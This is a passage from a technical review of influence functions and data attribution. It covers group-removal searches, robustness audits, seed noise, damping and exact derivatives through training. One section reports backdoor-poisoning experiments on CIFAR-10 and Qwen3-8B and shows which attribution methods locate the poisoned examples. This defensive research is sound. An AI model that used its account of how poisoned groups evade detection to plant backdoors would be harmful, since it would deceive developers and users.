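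They compared adaptive and one-pass searches in a linear regression predicting the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits. For each of 50 test examples, they selected groups of up to 100 training examples (50 for the network) and retrained without them. The groups chosen by the adaptive search had larger average effects on all three tasks. In a synthetic regression with two clusters of 50 examples pulling in opposite directions, the methods performed similarly for groups of up to 50. The adaptive search did clearly better for larger groups because it could then account for the removal of one cluster.

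The adaptive search requires much more computation. For the network, Hu and colleagues removed five images per round and continued training from the previous model instead of starting from scratch, but the evaluation still took about 28 hours.

It also can't reverse a bad choice. In the dataset with As and Bs, it removes a B first and then an A, which lowers the slope by 0.150 instead of the possible 0.214. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a method that finds the best group exactly when f depends on one regression coefficient and the adjustment for other features stays fixed. The actual effect is then a ratio:

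fall in coefficient = Σ xᵢrᵢ over the removed examples ÷ Σ xᵢ² over the remaining examples

Here rᵢ is the residual of example i. The method starts with a guess η for the largest possible effect, gives each example the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², and selects the k examples with the highest scores. The actual effect of removing that group becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the group stops changing. With η = 0, the method selects the two Bs, whose actual effect is 0.130. With η = 0.130, each A scores 7.7 and each B scores 6.5, so the method switches to the As, and the group no longer changes. For a million examples and groups of 100,000, the search takes less than 0.2 seconds.

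Konrad and Kuschnig applied this method to seven microcredit trials. Removing one observation was enough to flip the sign of the estimated effect in two of them, and removing 15 was enough in every trial. The adaptive search usually found groups with nearly the largest possible effect, but often not the most influential groups themselves. In a trial in Mongolia, when the aim was to lower the estimate, the most influential group changed abruptly at one group size. The adaptive search missed this change, and the gap between its result and the largest possible effect widened as the groups grew.

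### Groups that audits miss

An audit's more worrying error is to report that a conclusion is robust when removing a small group would overturn it. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for such errors in linear regressions on synthetic and real data. In each case, they knew that removing at most 1% of the data could flip the sign of a coefficient. They removed the points each method chose and reran the regression.

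| Data | Examples | Group known to flip the sign | Coefficient before and after | Top influence scores | Top leave-one-out effects | Adaptive leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier | 1,001 | 1 | about 1 → −1 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Small separate cluster | 1,010 | 10 | 0.52 → −0.99 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Main data with little spread | 1,010 | 10 | 7.40 → −1.04 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
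| Gene activity in mouse cells | 65,539 | 172 | 0.536 → −0.003 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| House prices and pool area | 340 | 3 | 208 → −6.7 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Bird measurements | about 130 | 1 | −0.69 → 0.40 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The outlier lies a million units from the other points in both directions. The fitted line passes almost exactly through it, so its residual is tiny and its influence score is about a billionth of its actual effect. The leverage correction makes the estimate accurate for one outlier but not for two close together, because removing either one leaves the other, which keeps the line almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues prove that, as such a pair moves further away, the sum of the two leave-one-out effects approaches zero, while their joint effect generally does not.

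In the gene data, neither one-pass method flipped the sign when allowed to remove up to 656 cells, even though removing 172 well-chosen cells was enough. The researchers had thinned the house-price data so that three houses made up about 1% of it, but both one-pass methods also failed on the full dataset.

The missed groups contained points with extreme leverage, unlike the households in the Mexican trial. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the data and using the adaptive search with exact leave-one-out effects. The search took 76 seconds on 75,000 examples with 50 features, compared with 0.03 seconds for sorting influence scores. Although it succeeded in these tests, it may still miss small groups that matter. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) stresses the need for lower bounds on how many points an analyst must remove to overturn a result,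 since a failed search doesn't provide one.

### Finding the documents behind a behaviour

The same problems can affect someone who scores training documents to find the source of a model's behaviour and then removes the top scorers. Selection favours documents whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 10,000 documents have no effect on the behaviour, and their scores are independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The predicted effect of removing 100 documents picked at random would usually be within 20 of the correct value, zero. The predicted effect of removing the 100 with the highest scores would be about 267. Retraining without the selected documents would reveal the error.

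Even a large actual effect doesn't show that the selected group is unusual, because the search picked it for its effect. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, therefore compare the group's effect with the largest effects that ordinary sampling variation would produce, rather than with those of random groups. In a dataset on the incomes of 32,561 people, removing the most influential 1% could raise the coefficient for being male from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021. Neither change was excessive by their test. In data on Boston house prices, removing 6 of 506 records shrank the coefficient for crime from −0.108 to −0.035, which was excessive (p = 0.001).

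Retraining without the top-scoring documents doesn't reveal influential documents that scored low. When near-copies together teach the model a behaviour, each can score lower than a document that has a modest effect and no copies. The model then still shows the behaviour after the top-scoring documents are removed, and the developer could wrongly conclude that it doesn't come from the training data.

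Clustering near-duplicate training examples before the search can help, but only if the developer estimates each cluster's effect as a whole, with a Newton step or by retraining, instead of adding up the scores of its examples.

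## Neural networks: single examples and groups compared with retraining

In a convex model with far more examples than parameters, influence estimates usually predict leave-one-out effects well and become less accurate as the removed group grows. In a neural network, they often fail even for a single example, partly because the estimates are inaccurate and partly because the retraining results they are compared with are noisy. The effects of removing larger groups are easier to distinguish from this noise, so the measured correlation can rise with group size even while the predictions of effect size become less accurate.

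### Seed noise

The random seed affected the outputs of Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier more than the choice of training subset did. A single example matters far less than a whole subset.

A rough calculation shows how much this limits any test. Suppose a network has 50,000 training examples whose effects add up, and the seed variance is 3.43 times the variance between random halves of the data, as in that classifier. Someone removes many random groups of the same size, averaging five retraining runs for each group. The middle column of the table gives the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. The last column gives the factor by which linear extrapolation gets the size of the effect wrong under a quadratic loss, which is 1/(1 − p) for a random group with drop fraction p.

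| Random examples removed | Highest possible correlation | Actual ÷ predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| 25,000 | 0.77 | 2.00 |

All the groups in a row have the same size, so the factor in the last column doesn't affect the correlation. The correlation could therefore be much higher for groups of 25,000 than for groups of 100, even though the predictions for the larger groups are only half as large as they should be. For a coherent group, the error in magnitude could be far greater.

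For single removals, reaching a correlation of even 0.5 would take about 14,000 training runs per example. Researchers can reduce the noise by giving the models trained with and without an example the same starting values and order of examples. This helps only while the two runs stay close together.

### Unfinished training and damping

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Practitioners usually stop training a network earlier, to save compute or avoid overfitting. In the ridge example with 100 topic examples, suppose training stopped at b = 0.8 instead of the minimum, b = 0.909. Retraining to convergence without one example gives b = 0.908, a rise of 0.108. Removing the example contributes −0.0008 to this change, and the rest comes from training for longer. Compared with the total change, the influence estimate would appear to have the wrong sign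 and be 130 times too small.

The curvature of the loss causes further trouble. A network's loss is almost flat in most directions, and the inverse Hessian makes small errors there enormous. In some directions the curvature is negative, and the formula then moves the parameters the wrong way. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant μ to the curvature in every direction:

predicted change in the parameters = (H + μI)⁻¹g

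Setting μ = 0.001 hardly changes the prediction in a direction with curvature 1, but makes it about 100 times smaller in a direction with curvature 0.00001.

Damping of this strength can't offset strongly negative curvature. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a curvature of about −5 in an image network where the regularisation was about 0.0001. Setting μ above 5 would make every curvature positive, but it would shrink the predicted movement a hundredfold in a direction with curvature 0.05. Many methods therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature for the usual losses. These methods still need damping for the flat directions, so the size of the predicted effect depends partly on a setting chosen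 for numerical stability.

### Five sources of disagreement

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining in a range of networks. Accuracy depended strongly on the network's width and depth, the test example and the method of inverting the Hessian. It improved with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi concluded that influence estimates in deep networks are often wrong.

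A year later, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the disagreement comes from. They built a series of training problems that starts with real retraining, ends with the influence estimate, and changes one thing at each step.

| Source of disagreement | Change at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original starting values |
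| Proximity gap | A penalty, equivalent to damping, keeps the parameters near their trained values |
| Non-convergence gap | A new loss, which the trained parameters already minimise, replaces the training loss |
| Linearisation error | A first-order approximation replaces retraining |
| Solver error | An approximate calculation with the inverse Hessian replaces the exact one |

They removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and measured how far each step moved the network's outputs on the training data. The tasks included regression, image classification, image reconstruction and language modelling. In the neural networks, the first three gaps caused most of the disagreement, and the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most of these networks. In a two-layer transformer trained on news text, the non-convergence gap was the largest. All five gaps were small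 in logistic regression.

For single examples in these networks, the error from linear extrapolation was a minor problem. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of an MNIST network's training data, this linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew.

They also varied other settings of the same network. Linearisation errors were smaller in wider networks, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced all five sources, in line with the 2021 findings. Contrary to those findings, depth had no strong effect. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap.

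### The proximal Bregman response

If the first three gaps cause most of the disagreement, the estimate may be an accurate answer to a different question. Bae and colleagues define that question through the proximal Bregman response, the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) ℓ_z(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ are the trained parameters and z is the removed example. Dᵢ measures how far the network's output on training example i has moved from its original value. With a squared-error loss, Dᵢ is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The middle term subtracts the loss on the removed example, and the last term is the damping penalty.

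Without the middle term, θₛ would already be the minimum, even if the original training stopped early, so any movement away from θₛ comes from the removal and not from extra training. In effect, the network trains on its own earlier predictions as labels while undoing the influence of one example.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and three versions of the actual change in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

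| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, two unrelated quantities can easily have a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so the correlations with retraining from scratch are indistinguishable from zero. The estimates could still contain information about the average effect, because the researchers retrained only once per removal instead of averaging over seeds. The agreement with the proximal Bregman response is much clearer and shows that the software computed roughly the intended derivative.

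Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence estimates, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require a prediction of retraining. Data deletion usually does require one, because a developer who wants to know what the model would have been without certain documents can't get that from a response computed with a penalty for any departure from the existing model.

The new reference also doesn't remove the error for large groups. In the ridge example, the proximal Bregman response without damping equals the result of retraining, so the influence estimate for the whole topic is still too small by a factor of 11.

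### How long a prediction stays valid

Fixing every random choice doesn't make two training runs stay close. Schioppa and colleagues analysed a pair of runs that differ only in a small change ε to the weights of some examples. If the learning rates over all the steps add up to S, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

CεS(1 + exp(2AS))

C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradients, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient change with the parameters. Linear extrapolation needs the distance to be small and proportional to ε. Because the bound grows exponentially with the number of training steps, a reweighting that is small enough for a hundred steps may be far too large for ten thousand.

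Such bounds are often much too pessimistic, so the researchers measured the distance. They continued training a BERT model for sentiment classification and a ResNet for CIFAR-10, giving 16 examples extra weight. The distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the natural logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At a rate of 30, 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00002 would multiply the distance by about 20.

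A test of the predictions themselves compared influence scores from the starting checkpoint with the changes in test loss after reducing the weight of one training example at a time and continuing training. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. The two runs in each comparison used the same batches in the same order, so different random choices can't explain the decline.

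A faulty derivative can easily spoil such a test. Conjugate gradient, the usual method for multiplying by the inverse Hessian, requires positive curvature. When Schioppa and colleagues used it, the correlations stayed around zero throughout. They switched to conjugate residual, a related method that also works with negative curvature.

They conclude that influence estimates can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test of them. They prove that if the Hessian is invertible, even with negative curvature, a small reweighting moves a stationary point of the loss at the rate given by the influence formula. But retraining may end somewhere else. Software can instead compute the exact derivative for a run with a fixed seed by differentiating through every step.

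### Single removals from 2,550 language models

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of single removals discussed here. Their method compresses the gradients of the training examples to make influence estimates practical for models with up to 70 billion parameters. They checked it against retraining using GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 1,024 passages from Wikipedia.

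The researchers picked 50 passages at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 models. Runs with the same seed shared their starting values and batches, except that the batch with the removed passage was one passage smaller. They measured the loss on 487 validation texts and averaged both the actual effects and the influence scores over the seeds.

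For each validation text, they compared the two rankings of the 50 removals. The average Spearman correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses the gradients. This is well above the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found for retraining from scratch. Averaging over seeds is probably one reason. But each run also had only 384 training steps, which left little time for paired runs to diverge, and each passage made up a thousandth of the training set, a much larger share than a document has in a normal corpus.

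The reported confidence interval, 0.385 to 0.408, includes uncertainty from the choice of validation texts but not from testing only 50 passages. The experiment measures only ranking, so the predicted effects could be much too large or too small.

The same paper reports results for random groups. Its LDS test used the full set of 232,585 passages, with 100 random halves and five models per half. Li and colleagues scored the same retrained models with several versions of the influence estimate:

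| Estimate | LDS |
|---|---|
| Products of compressed gradients, no Hessian | 0.058 |
| LoGRA, strong compression | 0.137 |
| LoGRA, weak compression | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, best setting | 0.343 |
| LoRIF without its second compression step | 0.388 |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed gradients | 0.394 |

EK-FAC approximates the Hessian using the layered structure of a network. All the estimates in the table are additive and were tested on the same groups with the same seed noise. Their scores differ because they approximate the gradients and the Hessian differently, so a low LDS here is partly a sign of an inaccurate derivative. The best scores are still far from 1, and the results don't show how much of the gap is due to seed noise and how much to the linear extrapolation. There is still a measurable correlation, unlike for the random groups in the small MNIST network that Basu and colleagues tested in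 2020.

LoRIF's correlation was slightly higher for single passages (0.40) than for random halves (0.34). The two results are hard to compare because the researchers averaged over 50 seeds in one case and five in the other, and the training sets differed in size by a factor of 227. They therefore neither confirm nor refute the calculation behind the earlier table, which showed that larger groups are easier to test.

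### Removing an example or adding weight to it

Influence formulas describe the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, so some evaluations add weight to an example instead of removing it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested whether the two interventions produce the same ranking of examples. They measured both effects by refitting the model, without using influence estimates.

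In a logistic regression on 20,000 clothing images, the agreement between influence estimates and retraining depended on how much weight was added to an image. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.98 for the smallest added weight, 0.00001, and fell to 0.77 for a weight of 0.1. If the training loss is an average over the examples, adding a weight of 0.1 amounts to adding 2,000 copies of one image.

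Leverage can explain the change in ranking. Under a quadratic loss, adding k copies of an example with leverage h changes the parameters by k times its influence, divided by 1 + kh. For 2,000 copies, the divisor is 3 if the leverage is 0.001 and 1.2 if it is 0.0001, so high-leverage examples fall in the ranking.

The researchers continued training a small image network, already trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, to compare adding weight to an example with removing it. The two interventions gave almost unrelated rankings, with a Kendall's τ of −0.05 for an added weight of 0.001 and 0.06 for a weight of 0.1. The effects had matching signs for only 5% and 11% of the examples, respectively, far below the 50% expected by chance. Unfinished training could produce this pattern, because extra steps can change the loss in the same direction whether an example gains weight or is removed.

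Two correct influence estimates can also disagree because they use a different f. In the logistic regression, ranking examples by their effect on the test loss agreed perfectly with ranking them by their effect on the log-odds of the correct class. When the raw score of the correct class replaced the log-odds, τ was only 0.41. Both comparisons use exact changes in the model's outputs after a single training step, so better derivatives wouldn't bring the rankings closer.

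### Retraining without the top-scored examples

For a top-scored group, a developer usually wants to know whether removal has a large effect in the predicted direction. Li and colleagues tested this in a second *LoRIF* experiment, on the full set of Wikipedia passages. For each of ten validation texts, they removed the passages with the highest or the lowest scores and retrained with three seeds. The table shows the average change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token.

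| Passages removed | Highest scores removed | Lowest scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing the supposedly helpful passages made the model worse at the text, and removing the supposedly harmful ones made it better. Smaller training sets also meant fewer training steps, but this applied equally to both kinds of removal, so it can't explain their opposite effects. The scores evidently distinguish helpful from harmful passages even in groups of 58,000.

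The paper gives no predicted changes in perplexity for these groups, so the results don't test whether the estimates get the size of the change right. The results are also hard to compare with the 2,550-model experiment, which used random passages and a much smaller training set. LoRIF did slightly better than LoGRA in both experiments, except for groups of 128, where the difference was too small to be clear.

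*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) compares additive scores with scores that account for overlap between examples. The method estimates how much more uncertain a prediction would become if a group of training examples were removed. For each correctly classified test example, the researchers removed a coherent group of top-scored training examples, all from the same class as the test example, then retrained the model and checked whether it now got the test example wrong.

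On clothing images, removing the groups chosen by the new method caused more errors than removing those chosen by influence estimates, and the difference widened as the groups grew, as expected if additive scores overcount near-duplicates. But on CIFAR-10, TRAK, an additive method, did almost as well as the new method. On a language task with BERT, EK-FAC influence estimates did better for small groups. The new scores also ignore training labels, so accounting for overlap may not be the only cause of the differences.

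Noisy labels provide a more practical test. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* describes a ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them with wrong labels. The researchers scored each image by its estimated harm to predictions on a trusted set, removed the top 10%, and retrained. With TracIn, a method that adds up gradient products from checkpoints saved during training, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when f was the score of the correct class and by 1.1 points when f was the loss. Removing random images lowered accuracy.

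### Coherent groups

Coherent groups resemble a deletion request more closely. The studies below test whether high-scoring examples belong to such a group, but none compares the predicted size of the group's effect with its actual size.

In one test, Tailor and colleagues used a group of images that taught a network a backdoor. They put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 50 images from each CIFAR-10 class and gave those images the wrong label. The trained network then mislabelled almost any test image with the pattern. For each of these mislabelled test images, the task was to find the 50 training images responsible.

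The 50 images that EK-FAC influence estimates scored highest included about three of the 50 poisoned images, and TRAK's top 50 included fewer than one on average. A simple comparison of the network's internal representations found 49. EK-FAC often ranked at least one poisoned image near the top, so a developer might believe they had found the source when most of the group was still in the data. Small gradients may partly explain why the estimates missed so many, because a network that already fits an example well has little gradient for it.

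First-order scores succeeded in a similar test on the language model Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions, 500 of them poisoned to teach it to answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. This backdoor worked on 81% of test questions. They then removed the 500 examples with the highest TracIn scores for the answer token, about 420 of them poisoned, and retrained. The backdoor's success rate fell to 5.3%, almost the same as after removing all the poisoned examples. When they used gradient similarity or TRAK to choose which examples to remove, the backdoor remained almost as effective as before.

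Using earlier checkpoints may have helped TracIn, since the model had not yet fitted the poisoned examples at that stage. The result also shows that a behaviour can disappear while some of the examples that teach it remain, as about 80 poisoned examples were still in the training data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, studied more natural groups in language-model pretraining. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned a fact. This let them check that the model had learned the property from those sentences. They then tested whether the same sentences ranked highly by influence scores from the full model.

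At the largest scale, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation, lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to chance. The researchers scored sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one. The share of target sentences among the top ten was up to 86% for quantifiers after "there is" or "there are", at most 51% for negation words and for questions such as "Which girls ran?", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a keyword search found perfectly.

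Many of the other high-scored sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". This matters for deletion because a filter for the target pattern leaves such sentences in the corpus. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed the most influential sentences that their grammatical filters had missed, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences.

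Facts were harder to trace and delete. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. The researchers had also retrained this model without the sentences that mentioned both parts, and without many that mentioned only one. The original model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and the retrained model lost 261 of these. Some of the remaining 400 or so may have survived because the filter missed other names for the same person or place, or because the model could guess the answer from related facts.

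The filtered model also got about 160 facts right that the original got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to removing competing answers, but they trained with only one seed per setting, so some of the gains and losses could be seed noise. Their influence scores can't predict how many facts a deletion will remove, because they scaled every gradient to the same length, which discards the size of each example's effect.

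## Exact derivatives through training, tested on random removals

Most comparisons of influence estimates with retrained neural networks can't separate three causes of disagreement: seed noise, an inaccurate derivative and the linear extrapolation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) eliminated the first two almost entirely by fixing every random choice in training and differentiating the model's final output back through each training step. For small random removals, its estimates nearly match the results of retraining. They become less accurate as the removed groups grow, and this decline must come from the extrapolation.

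### Predicting one particular model

Attribution methods usually predict how a newly trained model would behave on average over random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom instead predict how one specific model would have turned out if some of its data had been removed and everything else about the run, including the initial parameters and the order of the examples, had stayed the same. They call this single-model data attribution. With the rest of the run fixed, training twice on the same data gives the same model, so seed noise can't lower the score of a good estimate.

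Removing an example here means setting its weight to zero in every batch that contained it, while the other examples keep their places. If a developer instead deletes documents and reshuffles the rest, the new run will also differ from the original because of the changed order. Averaging single-model estimates over several seeds predicts the average effect of removal, but the computation grows with the number of seeds.

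### The backward pass

Let sⱼ be everything the optimiser stores after j steps, which includes the parameters and any running averages of past gradients. Each step computes the next state from the current one and from the example weights w:

sⱼ₊₁ = hⱼ(sⱼ, w)

After T steps, the output of interest is f(s_T). The backward pass starts there and works towards the beginning of training. It keeps track of Δⱼ, the derivative of the final output with respect to the state after j steps:

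Δ_T = ∇f(s_T)
Δⱼ = (∂hⱼ/∂sⱼ)ᵀ Δⱼ₊₁
contribution of step j = (∂hⱼ/∂w)ᵀ Δⱼ₊₁

The sum of the contributions over all steps is the exact derivative of f with respect to the example weights. The predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of its members' derivatives, so the estimates are still additive.

For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the formulas become

Δⱼ = (I − ηHⱼ) Δⱼ₊₁
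contribution of example i at step j = −η gᵢᵀΔⱼ₊₁

Here Hⱼ is the Hessian of the batch's loss and gᵢ is the example's gradient, both evaluated at that step's parameters. The calculation never inverts a Hessian, so it needs no damping, and it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

In the one-parameter ridge example, start at b = 0 and take three gradient steps on all 100 topic examples with a learning rate of 0.005. The parameter moves to 0.5, 0.725 and 0.826. Each further step shrinks a small change in b to 1 − 0.005 × 110 = 0.45 of its size, so Δ₃ = 1, Δ₂ = 0.45 and Δ₁ = 0.2025. One example has gradients of −1, −0.5 and −0.275 at the three steps, so the predicted effect of removing it is

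−0.005 × (1 × 0.2025 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.275 × 1) = −0.00351

Repeating the three steps without the example changes b by −0.00355. The inverse-Hessian formula, applied at b = 0.826, predicts a change of only −0.00158, because training stopped well before the minimum.

### The cost of one output

The backward pass uses the training states in reverse order, and storing every state of a long run takes too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and reruns training from them to recover the others. It splits the run into m segments, then splits each segment again, and so on. For a run of T steps, it stores roughly m log_m(T) states and requires 1 + log_m(T) runs of training. With 1,024 steps and m = 32, that is about 64 states and three runs.

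In practice, computing MAGIC's scores for one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom computed them in 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every output, while the computation needed for TRAK and EK-FAC barely grows with the number of outputs.

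For a single forget set, retraining once with the same seed takes less compute than one backward pass through training, and it gives the actual effect on every output. MAGIC is useful for comparing many possible groups by their effect on a few outputs.

### Smooth training

An exact derivative predicts the effect of removing examples well only if it stays roughly constant as the examples' weights fall to zero. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often give infinite or otherwise unhelpful derivatives. To measure this, they trained a model on the original data, again with a small change to the data, and a third time with twice that change. They checked whether the second half of the change moved each parameter in the same direction as the first half.

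Ilyas and Engstrom made ResNet-9's training smoother by widening the network, scaling down its final outputs, and placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, before the nonlinear functions instead of after them. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. Language models need a different change because the Adam optimiser divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. They added a small constant inside the root to keep the derivative from growing without bound.

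Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the estimate then leaves out the effect of the data used in those steps. Differentiating through pretraining from scratch remains difficult. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found in *MathaMAGICal* that derivatives through a full run overflowed, although derivatives through short stretches predicted the results of retraining well. Removing training data may therefore have less predictable effects on a model that a company trained in the usual way than on the models in these tests.

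### Results for random groups

Ilyas and Engstrom tested three models. They trained a ResNet-9 from scratch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia, and fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on about 270,000 examples of instructions, questions and answers. They removed random groups of training examples, retrained each model with the same random choices, and compared the predicted and actual losses on individual test examples.

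With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Existing methods reached 0.25 for ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B. For a randomly chosen test example from each task, MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms. Predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC weren't even the right order of magnitude, so the researchers rescaled them to fit on the same plots.

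A better derivative probably explains only part of the gap. TRAK usually combines several trained models to estimate an average effect, so it can't capture the part of one model's response that depends on its seed. The gap might be smaller in a test against the average of many retrained models.

MAGIC's accuracy declined at larger drop fractions such as 20%, although Ilyas and Engstrom describe the decline as slight. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, also computed exact derivatives and compared them with 300 retrained models at each of two drop fractions:

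| Model | Training steps | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on short stories | 256 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Since the derivative is exact and the seed is fixed, the remaining error must come from extrapolation, apart from small numerical errors. If we treat the LDS as a Pearson correlation, the linear prediction for ResNet-9 leaves about 17% of the variance between groups unexplained when 1% of the training examples are removed, and about 40% when 5% are removed. A uniform underestimate wouldn't change the ranking of groups, so the extrapolation error must differ from group to group, even though the groups are random.

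Ilyas and Engstrom argue that MAGIC is in some sense optimal among linear predictors, because it is nearly perfect for small removals. But it may not be optimal for large ones. Additive scores fitted to models retrained without 20% of the data could predict the effects of other 20% removals better than the derivative at full weight does.

### Training length and extrapolation error

The fine-tuned model in the table responded almost linearly to the removals, unlike the ResNet-9. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that fine-tuning was short and used a very low learning rate. The ridge example shows how the length of training can matter. The table below gives the effect on b of removing all 100 topic examples, again with a learning rate of 0.005. The derivative is exact in every row.

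| Training steps | Predicted change in b | Actual change in b | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.475 | −0.725 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.351 | −0.826 | 2.4 |
| 5 | −0.174 | −0.892 | 5.1 |
| 10 | −0.086 | −0.909 | 10.6 |

After one step, b is proportional to the number of topic examples, so the extrapolation is exact. Later steps make the relationship increasingly curved, because the examples then affect both the value b approaches and how fast b approaches it. As training nears the minimum, the error approaches the ordinary influence estimate's factor of 11.

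A high LDS after a short fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that influence estimates are accurate for longer training. It is also weak evidence that they are accurate for coherent groups, since both teams removed only random groups.

### Errors from the wrong optimiser

Many methods follow the training run but approximate the derivative to save computation. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied where these methods are inaccurate. They tested a very small removal by taking one example out of one batch and then continuing training with the same batches as before.

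Under plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the parameter change caused by removing an example by I − ηH, the same factor as in MAGIC's backward pass. Existing methods use this formula even for models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that is standard for language models. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, so removing one example also alters the direction and size of later updates. Deng and colleagues' correction, AdamW-influence, tracks changes in both averages as well as in the parameters, which roughly triples the computation.

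The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects on validation loss for the highest and lowest learning rates reported in the main comparison.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
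| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, and lower learning rates gave better predictions. But at a lower learning rate, the model also learns less in the same number of steps. The digit networks trained for fewer than 100 steps. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.00001 each parameter moved by about 0.001 at most. The best correlations for these networks therefore come from models that training had barely changed.

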